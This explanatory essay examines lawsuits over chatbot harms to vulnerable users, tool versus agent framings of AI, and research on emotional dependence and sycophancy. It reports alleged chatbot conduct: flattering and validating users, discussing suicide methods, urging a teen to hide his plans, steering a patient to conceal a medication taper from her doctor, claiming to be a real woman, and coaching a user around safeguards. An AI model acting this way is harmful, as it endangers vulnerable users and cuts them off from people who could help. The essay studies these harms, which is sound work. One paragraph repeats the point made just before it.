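# Chatbot harms to vulnerable users, and whether the tool and agent framings of AI can explain them

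## Two framings of AI: tool and agent

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for work, advice and company, and some have come to harm in the course of long conversations with one. Some developed an emotional dependence that they found hard to control and that displaced other relationships or disrupted daily life. Others became convinced of false things while the chatbot confirmed and elaborated on their beliefs. Journalists call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Since 2024, families have sued Character.AI, whose customers chat with invented characters, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over deaths and breakdowns that followed such conversations.

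Vulnerable users are people whose age, illness, isolation or current crisis makes a given reply more harmful to them than to most people. In most cases of harm to these users, nobody set out to misuse the chatbot, and nobody has shown that the chatbot was pursuing a plan. These cases don't fit easily into two common ways of thinking about AI. Some people see AI as a tool and look for the person who misused it or the firm that built it badly. Others see advanced AI as an agent and worry about what goals it will pursue.

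### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text and have it guess the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). After each guess, they use a method called gradient descent to adjust the numbers so that the correct word becomes slightly more probable. After enough text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, in *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025), stresses that nobody programs such a system in the traditional sense. It reproduces patterns from billions of documents, which makes it surprisingly accurate much of the time but also prone to citing books that do not exist.

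A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer the user. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called fine-tuning. They first train it on examples of good replies, then use human ratings. Typically a rater sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot towards replies that this second model scores highly. Some companies have also used ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. Training on approval is one suspected cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

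After training, the model's numbers normally stay fixed while people talk to it, but its input changes. The company places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not usually see, before the user's words. Zuckerman writes that someone who asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a one-paragraph summary unknowingly sends along thousands of extra instructions, on matters as particular as song lyrics. These instructions can deal directly with flattery. On 25 April 2025, ChatGPT's system prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". By 28 April, after users had complained, OpenAI had replaced it with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Both versions appear in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

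The rest of the input is the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. A model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so with each new message the software sends it the system prompt and the conversation again, and the model continues the text. If the conversation is too long to fit, the software cuts or condenses it. A reply that would be very unlikely at the third turn may therefore be quite likely at the three-hundredth, because the text to be continued then holds hundreds of similar turns. Developers did not always plan for this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) gives the early example of Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in extended conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to go beyond a handful of turns.

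Several products now add memory across chats. The software saves notes about the user, or looks up passages from earlier conversations, and inserts them into the input of a new one. The model is the same for everyone, but the saved text differs, so a person who has spent weeks on a private theory may open a new chat and get replies that already draw on it. Companion chatbots, which companies design or market to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations, rely heavily on this memory.

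People who agree on every step of this description still disagree about what kind of thing comes out at the end.

### AI as a tool

The tool framing is the view that AI is a technology people use, and that its harms therefore come from misuse, defects, accidents or the way society deploys it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is its best-known statement. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but were not a new species. AI, they write, is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The recommendation makes the view harder to test, because no chatbot case could refute a proposal about how people ought to treat chatbots.

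On their account, AI's benefits and harms arise after a laboratory develops a method, as firms build products on it and people and organisations adopt those products and slowly change their habits and rules around them. They reduce their whole thesis to this causal chain in a guide published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Because the chain is long, they argue, individuals, institutions and lawmakers have many places to intervene, and the speed at which laboratories improve their models matters less than most people think.

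Narayanan and Kapoor sort the risks into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic harms. They give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where market incentives fall short. An arms race, in their sense, is a contest in which careless firms push out careful ones, as happened with steamboats and meatpacking. Their example of misuse is a fraudulent email. A model cannot detect whether a request for a persuasive message comes from a marketer or a thief, so they would put the main defences downstream, in spam filters and staff training. Systemic harms, such as growing inequality or the erosion of trust, arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, with AI as an amplifier. In nearly all of these cases, a person or an institution supplies the purpose.

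Misalignment is the exception, and their treatment of it is narrow. They define a misaligned AI as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user, even though nobody means harm and the system works as designed. They mention everyday cases, such as toxic chatbot output, but discuss only catastrophic ones. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurement resolved the uncertainty. They doubt the classic story of an AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources, because a system that interpreted orders this way would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it large ones.

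### AI as an agent

In the agent framing, advanced AI is a goal-directed, mind-like system, and its characteristic harm comes from pursuing goals nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, give the starkest version of this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The "it" in the title is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task.

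*Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, says that an AI "wants" something when it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Calling an AI "goal-directed" in this sense does not imply that it has feelings. Critics dispute this use of "wants". In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the reviewer at Computational Complexity has no doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences at all.

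Yudkowsky and Soares think that wanting, in their thin sense, comes with competence. They illustrate this with a series of medical problems in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities*. If a simple drug can cure Alzheimer's disease, an AI with good intuitions about drugs could find it. But a cure for ageing seems to them to call for a system that runs its own experiments, decides where to spend its effort and keeps going when it meets obstacles. AI companies want systems that can solve problems like that, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to end up building driven ones, whether or not they intended to.

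*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses evolution to explain why an AI's drives might point somewhere bad. A squirrel hoards nuts without any idea of winter, because natural selection found a blind urge to hoard much sooner than it could have found a brain that plans for the cold. Similarly, a liking for sugar once led people to nutritious food, but now that sweets are easy to get, it leads them away from it. The paper argues that gradient descent is blind in a similar way, since it strengthens whatever inner mechanism most easily improves the measured behaviour. On this account, the trained AI ends up with drives that matched its makers' wishes only under training conditions, and if it has superhuman ability, it will use the world's resources for some end that looks pointless to us. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if the AIs do not care about people at all, "we tend to die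 as a side effect".

So harm starts inside the model, in training, and deployment only exposes it. People can hold the agent framing while accepting different amounts of this account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which, on one branch, a misaligned AI kills most people with a bioweapon. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, answered Narayanan and Kapoor directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes, among other things, their thesis that people can keep AI under control without aligning it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the 2026 Davos meeting that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), which is sceptical of such talk, reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thinks so too.

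### Views in between

Both framings, as set out here, are ideal types, meaning simplified cases that are useful for comparison but that few people match. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their argument that AI will change the labour market slowly but rejects their reassurance about safety. He is troubled that AI has dangerous abilities its developers did not foresee. Zuckerman is "deeply sympathetic" to the normal-technology argument but objects to the word "normal", because programmers of his generation could count on computers to be logical and AI systems are not.

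Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that mixing their causal picture with that of AI 2027 may produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. But they also concede that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The warning seems overdrawn to me for chatbots, because the dispute there is about products already on sale and nobody needs a theory of superintelligence to take part.

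Their warning seems overstated for chatbots, because people can debate products already on sale without a theory of superintelligence. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell, for instance, reads their argument as leaving room for laws against the current harms of generative AI.

Before the chatbot cases, contributors to Lawfare had argued that some AI risks, such as instability in nuclear deterrence, fit neither of the usual categories, "misuse" and "accident", and that analysts should also look at the structure of the situation.

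### The claim against both framings

The chatbot cases have led to a stronger complaint, that a group of harms has appeared that involves neither deliberate misuse nor strategic goal pursuit, and that nobody working from either framing predicted it. Both parts of this claim are open to dispute.

Misuse here means use by someone who intends harm, though lawyers also use the word for use that breaks a product's terms or that its maker could not foresee. Strategic goal pursuit means selecting actions across situations because they serve an end, with concealment or planning where that helps. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their critics that chatbots show local behaviour that pushes users towards delusion, with no consistent strategy behind it. In *AI-Induced Psychosis* (August 2025), they observed that when ChatGPT has strong influence over a deluded hedge fund manager, it does not get him to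 pay other vulnerable people to chat with it.

Even if that is right, the cases may still fit one or both framings, though they lack the most characteristic harm of each. The tool framing allows for harms other than malicious use, and a chatbot that injures a well-meaning user may simply be a defective product. The agent framing does not require a scheming chatbot either. Misalignment is a lasting difference between what a system is disposed to do and what its developers intended, so a crude impulse to flatter would qualify, much as the squirrel's urge to hoard does.

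The half about prediction is less clear-cut. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide that AI companions and some effects of sycophancy "have taken most observers by surprise". In a footnote they added that many people, including themselves, had discussed mental-health problems and addiction in connection with chatbots, mostly by analogy with social media, and that it is easier to foresee such trouble in general than to predict its particular form. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient* that the cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" would lead one to expect, though they admit on the same page that they can only speculate about why the models behave this way.

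An explanation produced after the fact, often with an added assumption, is an accommodation and earns less credit than a prediction. Families first sued in 2024, before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay or Yudkowsky and Soares's book existed, so neither can count as a forecast of the harms alleged in those first suits. The timing differs for delusions. The Reddit thread that set off much of the press coverage appeared in late April 2025, about two weeks after the essay and more than four months before the book.

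## The lawsuits, and what the harms have in common

Most of what the public knows about these harms comes from lawsuits, and a complaint gives only the plaintiff's account. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote from conversations that can run to thousands of exchanges, and no jury is known to have weighed their selection against the company's version. Nearly every claim about what a chatbot did to a particular person is therefore still an allegation.

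### What the families allege

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had been having sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men that August and licensed some of Character.AI's technology. Character.AI argued that its users have a free-speech right to receive what the chatbot produces, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In May 2025 the judge let Garcia's central claims go forward.

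In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle her case along with others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the settlement came before the court reached the merits. So the suit that began this litigation ended without a finding on whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

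Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was writing that he felt lonely and empty. His dog and his grandmother had recently died. The parents allege that ChatGPT answered warmly, asked questions that kept him talking and affirmed his darkest thoughts. They concede that it sometimes mentioned crisis resources, but call these mentions perfunctory. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything. They also allege that it discussed suicide methods with him and urged him to hide his intentions from his family.

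Adam died on 11 April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered that any cause lay at least partly in Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*).

On 6 November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four are over deaths: Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joshua Enneking, whose age the lawyers give as 26 in one place and 32 in another; and Joe Ceccanti, 48. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks are suing on their own behalf. The lawyers say the plaintiffs first used ChatGPT for ordinary things such as schoolwork, recipes or spiritual guidance.

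Those lawyers then asked for a single judge to oversee the seven suits and the Raine case. Their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the injuries in all eight. The standard manuals contain no such diagnosis, and the label fits some cases badly. The Raines' complaint opens with a boy's growing despair and his attachment to a chatbot, and contains little about false beliefs.

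The suits over Suzanne Adams centre on delusion. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Both estates sued, hers in a California state court and his in the federal court in San Francisco. His estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to the killing and to suicide. OpenAI tried to have the federal case dismissed, or paused while the state case went ahead, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026; Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025).

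Seeborg's reason matters for defining these harms. In a passage quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he wrote that two questions need not have the same answer: whether the model encourages delusions and harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death, and whether it encourages delusions and self-harm in a way that caused her son's. A court may therefore have to trace two different routes from the chatbot to a death, even when the conversations and delusions are the same.

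Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, and his parents sued in San Francisco that October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's account. For nearly three years he had occasionally asked ChatGPT about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he did not want to get involved in anything harmful. Over the next three months, the family says, the replies steered him towards Nietzsche and nihilism. On 30 March he asked directly about ending his life. His parents were asleep in the same house and did not learn of it until after his death 23 days later. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that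 the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek philosophers' term for living well, came up 32 times in three sessions.

The accounts from the family's side differ on who started the philosophical conversations. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the Habibs, says that ChatGPT led the boy into them "unprompted". In the version LBCI reports, he raised the subject himself with a sensible and cautious question, and the alleged harm lies in how ChatGPT's replies developed. The second version is more detailed and more typical, since in most of these cases the user raises the topic.

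According to the petition, the first eight suits all concern GPT-4o, a model that critics had faulted for being too agreeable. The Habib case almost certainly involves a later model, because the exchange took place on 30 March, after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. If the family's account is right, withdrawing GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

The complaints resemble one another closely, partly because Tech Justice Law worked on Garcia, Raine, the seven November suits and Habib. The petition names five features that allegedly foster dependency (memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, insistence on continuing the conversation and round-the-clock availability) in almost the same words as the Raine complaint. Lawyers commonly reuse language, so similarities between complaints are weaker evidence than they seem that the underlying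 events were similar. The chat logs deserve more weight where outsiders can read them.

### Where the cases stand

California lets one judge manage pretrial work for suits that raise the same questions in different courts, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California applied this procedure to twelve suits, under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the suits, while Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which acts for Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. Without ruling on the merits, Murphy recommended San Francisco for the joint proceeding and halted all twelve cases until a trial judge could take them over.

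The number of lawsuits has grown since. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July 2026 that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and that the litigation might last for years. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site The San Francisco Focal, put the number at 33 on 1 December.

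Some of the growth came in one week of October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints over two days, eight of them from state attorneys general. The private plaintiffs included Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic. Their lawyers say that Hill had longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and that Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Both are recovering.

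By early December 2026 no verdict was known in any of the chatbot cases, and press coverage of the San Francisco proceeding gave no trial date. The remaining cases may settle before a verdict, as Garcia's did. If they do, courts could spend years ruling on legal motions without ever deciding what a chatbot did to anyone.

### A definition

Suppose the main allegations are true. The users began with something harmless, such as homework, a book or a wish for company. Over weeks or months, the conversation changed what they believed or how much they relied on the chatbot. Their later messages reflected the change, and the chatbot based its next replies on those messages.

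The category can therefore be defined by three conditions. First, the harm arises from the user's own beliefs or attachment, as these develop over many exchanges with a chatbot. Second, the user did not turn to the chatbot to hurt other people. Third, the chatbot's replies can be explained without supposing that it was carrying out a plan.

The condition about beliefs needs care, because all bad advice works through belief. A man who poisons himself with a mushroom that a chatbot called edible has also acted on a belief. But his belief did not shape the reply, and he could have got the same wrong answer on his first message or from a badly edited field guide. In the Raine and Soelberg cases, as the plaintiffs tell them, the user's state of mind shaped the replies, and the replies worsened that state of mind before the next message. National Law Review makes a similar distinction, observing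 that the coordinated cases have nothing to do with invented facts or bad business advice.

The boundary depends on whether earlier exchanges changed the later replies, not on how many exchanges there were. Adam Raine's parents report thousands of chats, while Mathias Habib's father reports a few conversations over three months. If a product remembers previous chats, earlier ones may change later replies even when each session is short.

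The condition about plans concerns what an explanation requires, and it doesn't rule out that some chatbots plan. The line about Adam's brother is a good test because it looks like manipulation. A person who said it would probably be trying to isolate the boy. But by then the conversation had for months cast ChatGPT as the friend who understands, and a plausible continuation would stay in that role. Jealous, flattering confidants are common in the writing such models learn from. The Raines themselves attribute the purpose to OpenAI, alleging that it deliberately designed its product to foster dependency. That would be the company's plan, and the allegation could be true or false regardless of what happens inside the model.

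The definition also requires that the harm *come about through* the exchange, and in most of the cases nobody has established this. Someone who was already falling ill may talk to a chatbot a great deal because of the illness, and the logs would look much the same as if the chatbot had caused it. So a lawsuit can at most show that a case would belong to the category if the plaintiffs are right about the cause.

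### Hard cases

A teenager in distress might get past a chatbot's refusal by presenting the request as fiction. This may well be misuse in the legal sense, since it breaks the terms of service, and the list of improper uses in OpenAI's answer to the Raines is broad enough to cover it. But it isn't misuse in the ordinary sense, because the teenager means no harm to anyone else. Whether the case belongs in the misuse category depends on what caused the harm. If the teenager only extracted a dangerous fact, the failure resembles a pharmacy giving a restricted drug to the wrong customer, and a better safeguard would fix it. If months of conversation had already deepened the teenager's despair, the trick accounts for only the last step, and a safeguard that worked on that occasion would not have prevented the earlier harm.

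The death of Bowen Wan is harder to classify. She was a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer in Seattle who had had epilepsy since she was 14. After learning that she would be laid off, she began to worry that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a day-by-day schedule that took her dose to zero in about 25 days, without a doctor's approval. She died around 12 February, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that the model is no longer available.

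This appears to be bad medical advice, and her neurologist told *The New York Times* that a doctor who gave it would have committed malpractice. The category seems unnecessary, since she might have followed a wrong schedule from a website too.

City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the *Times*, which reviewed her chat history, found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She described confusion, lost time and symptoms like those of her earlier seizures. In some exchanges, ChatGPT allegedly reassured her when it should have sent her to a doctor. Her parents also allege that it advised her not to mention the reduction at an appointment and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed it. A website could have given her the same schedule, but if the allegations are true, ChatGPT also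 answered her doubts as they arose and steered her away from the people who could have corrected the mistake.

So the Wan case contains both kinds of failure. The schedule was bad advice, and the weeks of reassurance fit the definition fairly well, even though nobody describes her as deluded or in love with a chatbot. The definition shouldn't require strong emotion. She seems to have developed trust, which is a form of reliance that can grow in the same way.

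Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. This is a case of bad advice if he would have trusted the answers without the religious language, but it is closer to Wan's case if that language gave them an authority they would otherwise have lacked for him. Settling the question would require the order and content of his messages.

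Users who plan violence are easier to classify, at least in principle. James Gates, one of the October plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife work out how to kill him. North Carolina prosecutors dropped their case against her in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. If Gates is right, she already intended to kill him and used the chatbot to get information, which is misuse in the ordinary sense. In his account, the person at risk was not the user, and neither delusion nor attachment was involved.

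The school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia is a less clear-cut case. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content, without telling the police, and the shooter had opened a second one. Victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district have brought 41 suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), they argue that OpenAI should have alerted the authorities. In November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suits, saying that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

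The closed account makes this misuse in the legal sense, but whether it was misuse in the ordinary sense depends on what the user wanted, and when. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* quotes a ruling in which a judge said "a central issue" was how ChatGPT responded to a person who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. The article also relays a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to avoid its safeguards. So a user can be both vulnerable and dangerous, and getting around a safeguard does not prove that the user worked out how to do it alone.

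Soelberg also killed someone, but his case still seems to belong to the category, so the definition depends on what the user wanted when turning to the chatbot, and not only on what the user finally did. According to his estate, he had no wish to hurt his mother when he first turned to the chatbot, but delusions that it encouraged led him to want to. One of the settled Character.AI cases is somewhat similar. A 17-year-old's chatbot allegedly suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time, and nobody claims that he had opened the app to plan a murder. The sequence at Tumbler Ridge is in dispute. The judge ordered the logs unsealed on 8 December, with some redactions, and they could show whether the violent intention came first.

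This test is weak because intentions rarely have a clear starting date. A person with half-formed violent thoughts may go to a chatbot to see how it responds, and there may be no good answer to whether the intention came first. At most, one can say that the intention and the conversation were present at the same time, and that a company that plans only for malicious users will read the conversation differently from one that also expects disturbed users.

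A chatbot that claims to be a real person raises another difficulty, because the harm seems to come from a plain lie. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man, cognitively impaired after a stroke, who set off to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman. He fell on the way and died of his injuries. The assurance was false and dangerous whether or not he had grown attached to the chatbot, but it moved him because flirtatious exchanges had come before it. Most people would not set off to meet a stranger just because she claimed to be real and waiting in New York. A chatbot playing a woman will also tend, without any plan, to say yes when asked whether she is real, as a woman would. The case therefore fits the definition, though a simple rule against such claims might have prevented the harm. If a swindler had set up the same chatbot to lure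 people out of their homes, the harm would count as misuse because the purpose would be the swindler's.

### Where the vulnerability lies

People normally use "vulnerable user" to mean a kind of person, and some of the suits fit that meaning. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises the complaint of a Californian with bipolar disorder, who says that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Someone without the illness would probably have ended the conversation after getting the same replies.

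Character.AI took a similar view in October 2025, when it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and introduce age checks. A company can at least try to verify age. But a similar limit at OpenAI would not have helped Shamblin, who was 23, Irwin, who was 30, or Ceccanti and Brooks, who were both 48. Screening for a diagnosis would not have helped those who had none.

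In other cases, the harm seems to depend on what the person was going through at the time. Adam Raine had just lost his grandmother and his dog. Bowen Wan was facing the loss of her job and a series of interviews. Mariah Hill was grieving. They might have had the same conversations a year earlier without harm. To protect them, a company would have had to notice a change in them, which it could hardly do with a form at registration.

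The Habib family's account challenges both ideas. They say that Mathias had no history of mental illness, no pattern of heavy use and no conflict at home, and that a police investigation confirmed this. If so, the conversation itself helped to make him vulnerable, and the chatbot's replies in March were dangerous to him partly because of its replies in January and February. But a family can miss a lot in a 15-year-old, mental illness can go unrecorded, and plaintiffs who have to prove that a chatbot caused a death have a strong reason to stress how well their son was beforehand. His age also made him vulnerable, regardless of the conversation.

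Still, the Habib case is not the only support for the idea that an exchange can make someone vulnerable. When Character.AI announced its ban, lawyers for families suing the company worried about young users who had grown emotionally dependent on its chatbots and would suddenly lose access. Losing access was a risk to these users only because they had started using the chatbots.

So vulnerability can come from the person, from their circumstances at the time or, if the plaintiffs are right, from the conversations with the chatbot. A safety test that sends one alarming message in a new chat can show how the model responds to a stranger in crisis, but not how it would respond to someone it has been agreeing with for three months.

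### Where risk lists put such harms

Lists of AI risks include most of the ingredients of these cases but have no obvious place for the combination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These cases don't fit under malicious use, because the users meant no harm to others. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal boy has surely malfunctioned in some sense, but the word suggests a system that fails at its task. A reply that is fluent, attentive and exactly what the user seemed to want can look like success on many of the measures a developer might use.

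The paper covers companion chatbots mainly under systemic risks, in a discussion of human autonomy. This placement suits concerns about what happens to friendship or judgement when millions of people confide in software, but it fits an individual death less well. A harm that reaches one person through one conversation is not systemic in the way mass unemployment would be, though the same harm repeated over hundreds of millions of users might be.

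The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles its most dangerous capabilities, tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a capability had to threaten severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Deaths that occur one at a time, in unconnected conversations, do not easily meet that threshold. OpenAI instead covered suicide and self-harm in its routine safety tests. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to those tests.

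Bowen Wan's parents cite another OpenAI document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and which rules a user may override. According to IBTimes UK, they argue that it treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. There may be good reasons for the difference, since a flat ban on medical guidance would also stop many harmless and useful answers. But even a firm rule would apply to the content of a reply. It would have caught the tapering schedule but not obviously the reassurance that followed, because "that sounds like a normal adjustment" is not a prescription.

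State attorneys general do not need a theory of these harms and list everything. The complaints that Bernard and Hendrix describe include the encouragement of delusions and suicide alongside poor tax advice, the collection of children's data and agents that commit computer crimes. Such a list misses little, but it does not show which harms have a common cause, and so which ones a single change to the product might reduce.

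## Emotional dependence on a chatbot

The families' lawyers say that ChatGPT fosters dependency, but a legal complaint can leave that term vague. To measure dependence, researchers must distinguish it from heavy use, fondness for the chatbot, and habits such as opening it every night.

### What counts as dependence

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot in the full sense when they rely on it emotionally, struggle to control that reliance, and suffer for it elsewhere in life. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured parts of this with separate questionnaires. Their emotional dependence score, from 1 to 5, covers how distressed people feel when they are away from the chatbot and how much they think they need it. Their problematic use score covers compulsive use that damages health or social life. Someone who misses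 a chatbot badly but still sees friends every weekend would score high for emotional dependence. They wouldn't be dependent in the full sense, though, because the chatbot hasn't displaced anything in their life.

Hours of use are a poor measure of emotional dependence. A translator who has ChatGPT open all day may hardly care when it goes down. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which the most involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

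Affection is hard to tell apart from dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet's. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. The Replika users' attachment is not necessarily a disorder, since people also love and mourn their dogs.

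Habitual chatbot use can look like dependence to an observer. Among 14 Replika users whose interviews De Freitas cites, some kept the app open while they worked and others talked to it before bed. To tell whether any of them was dependent, we would need to know what would happen to them if the app disappeared and what they had given up for it.

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by a Reddit user who, during a period of isolation and stress, exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion chatbot over more than a year. An update then made the chatbot cooler and more distant. The user felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing that it was not a person, and then stopped using it. The grief fits the questionnaire for dependence, but the user did manage to leave, and it is unknown whether they could have left the warmer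 version.

### How it may build up

Availability is the simplest factor in emotional dependence. A friend has to sleep and may be tired of the subject, while a chatbot answers readily at any hour. Companion chatbots combine constant availability with the ability to answer. De Freitas points out that a treasured object is always there but cannot answer, and that people can answer but are not always there.

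*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that participants expressed dependence on chatbots after they had disclosed their problems and received support. In several conversations with a chatbot called Psychologist, one man discussed a girl he liked, and he came to rely on it for what to do next. Another participant felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". This participant's loneliness may have come before the chatbot, which makes it hard to tell where the dependence started.

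The support is often flattering. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a version that took their side, and half got one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other half did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves about 13% more likely to use it again for such questions.

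In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, and it made no difference whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

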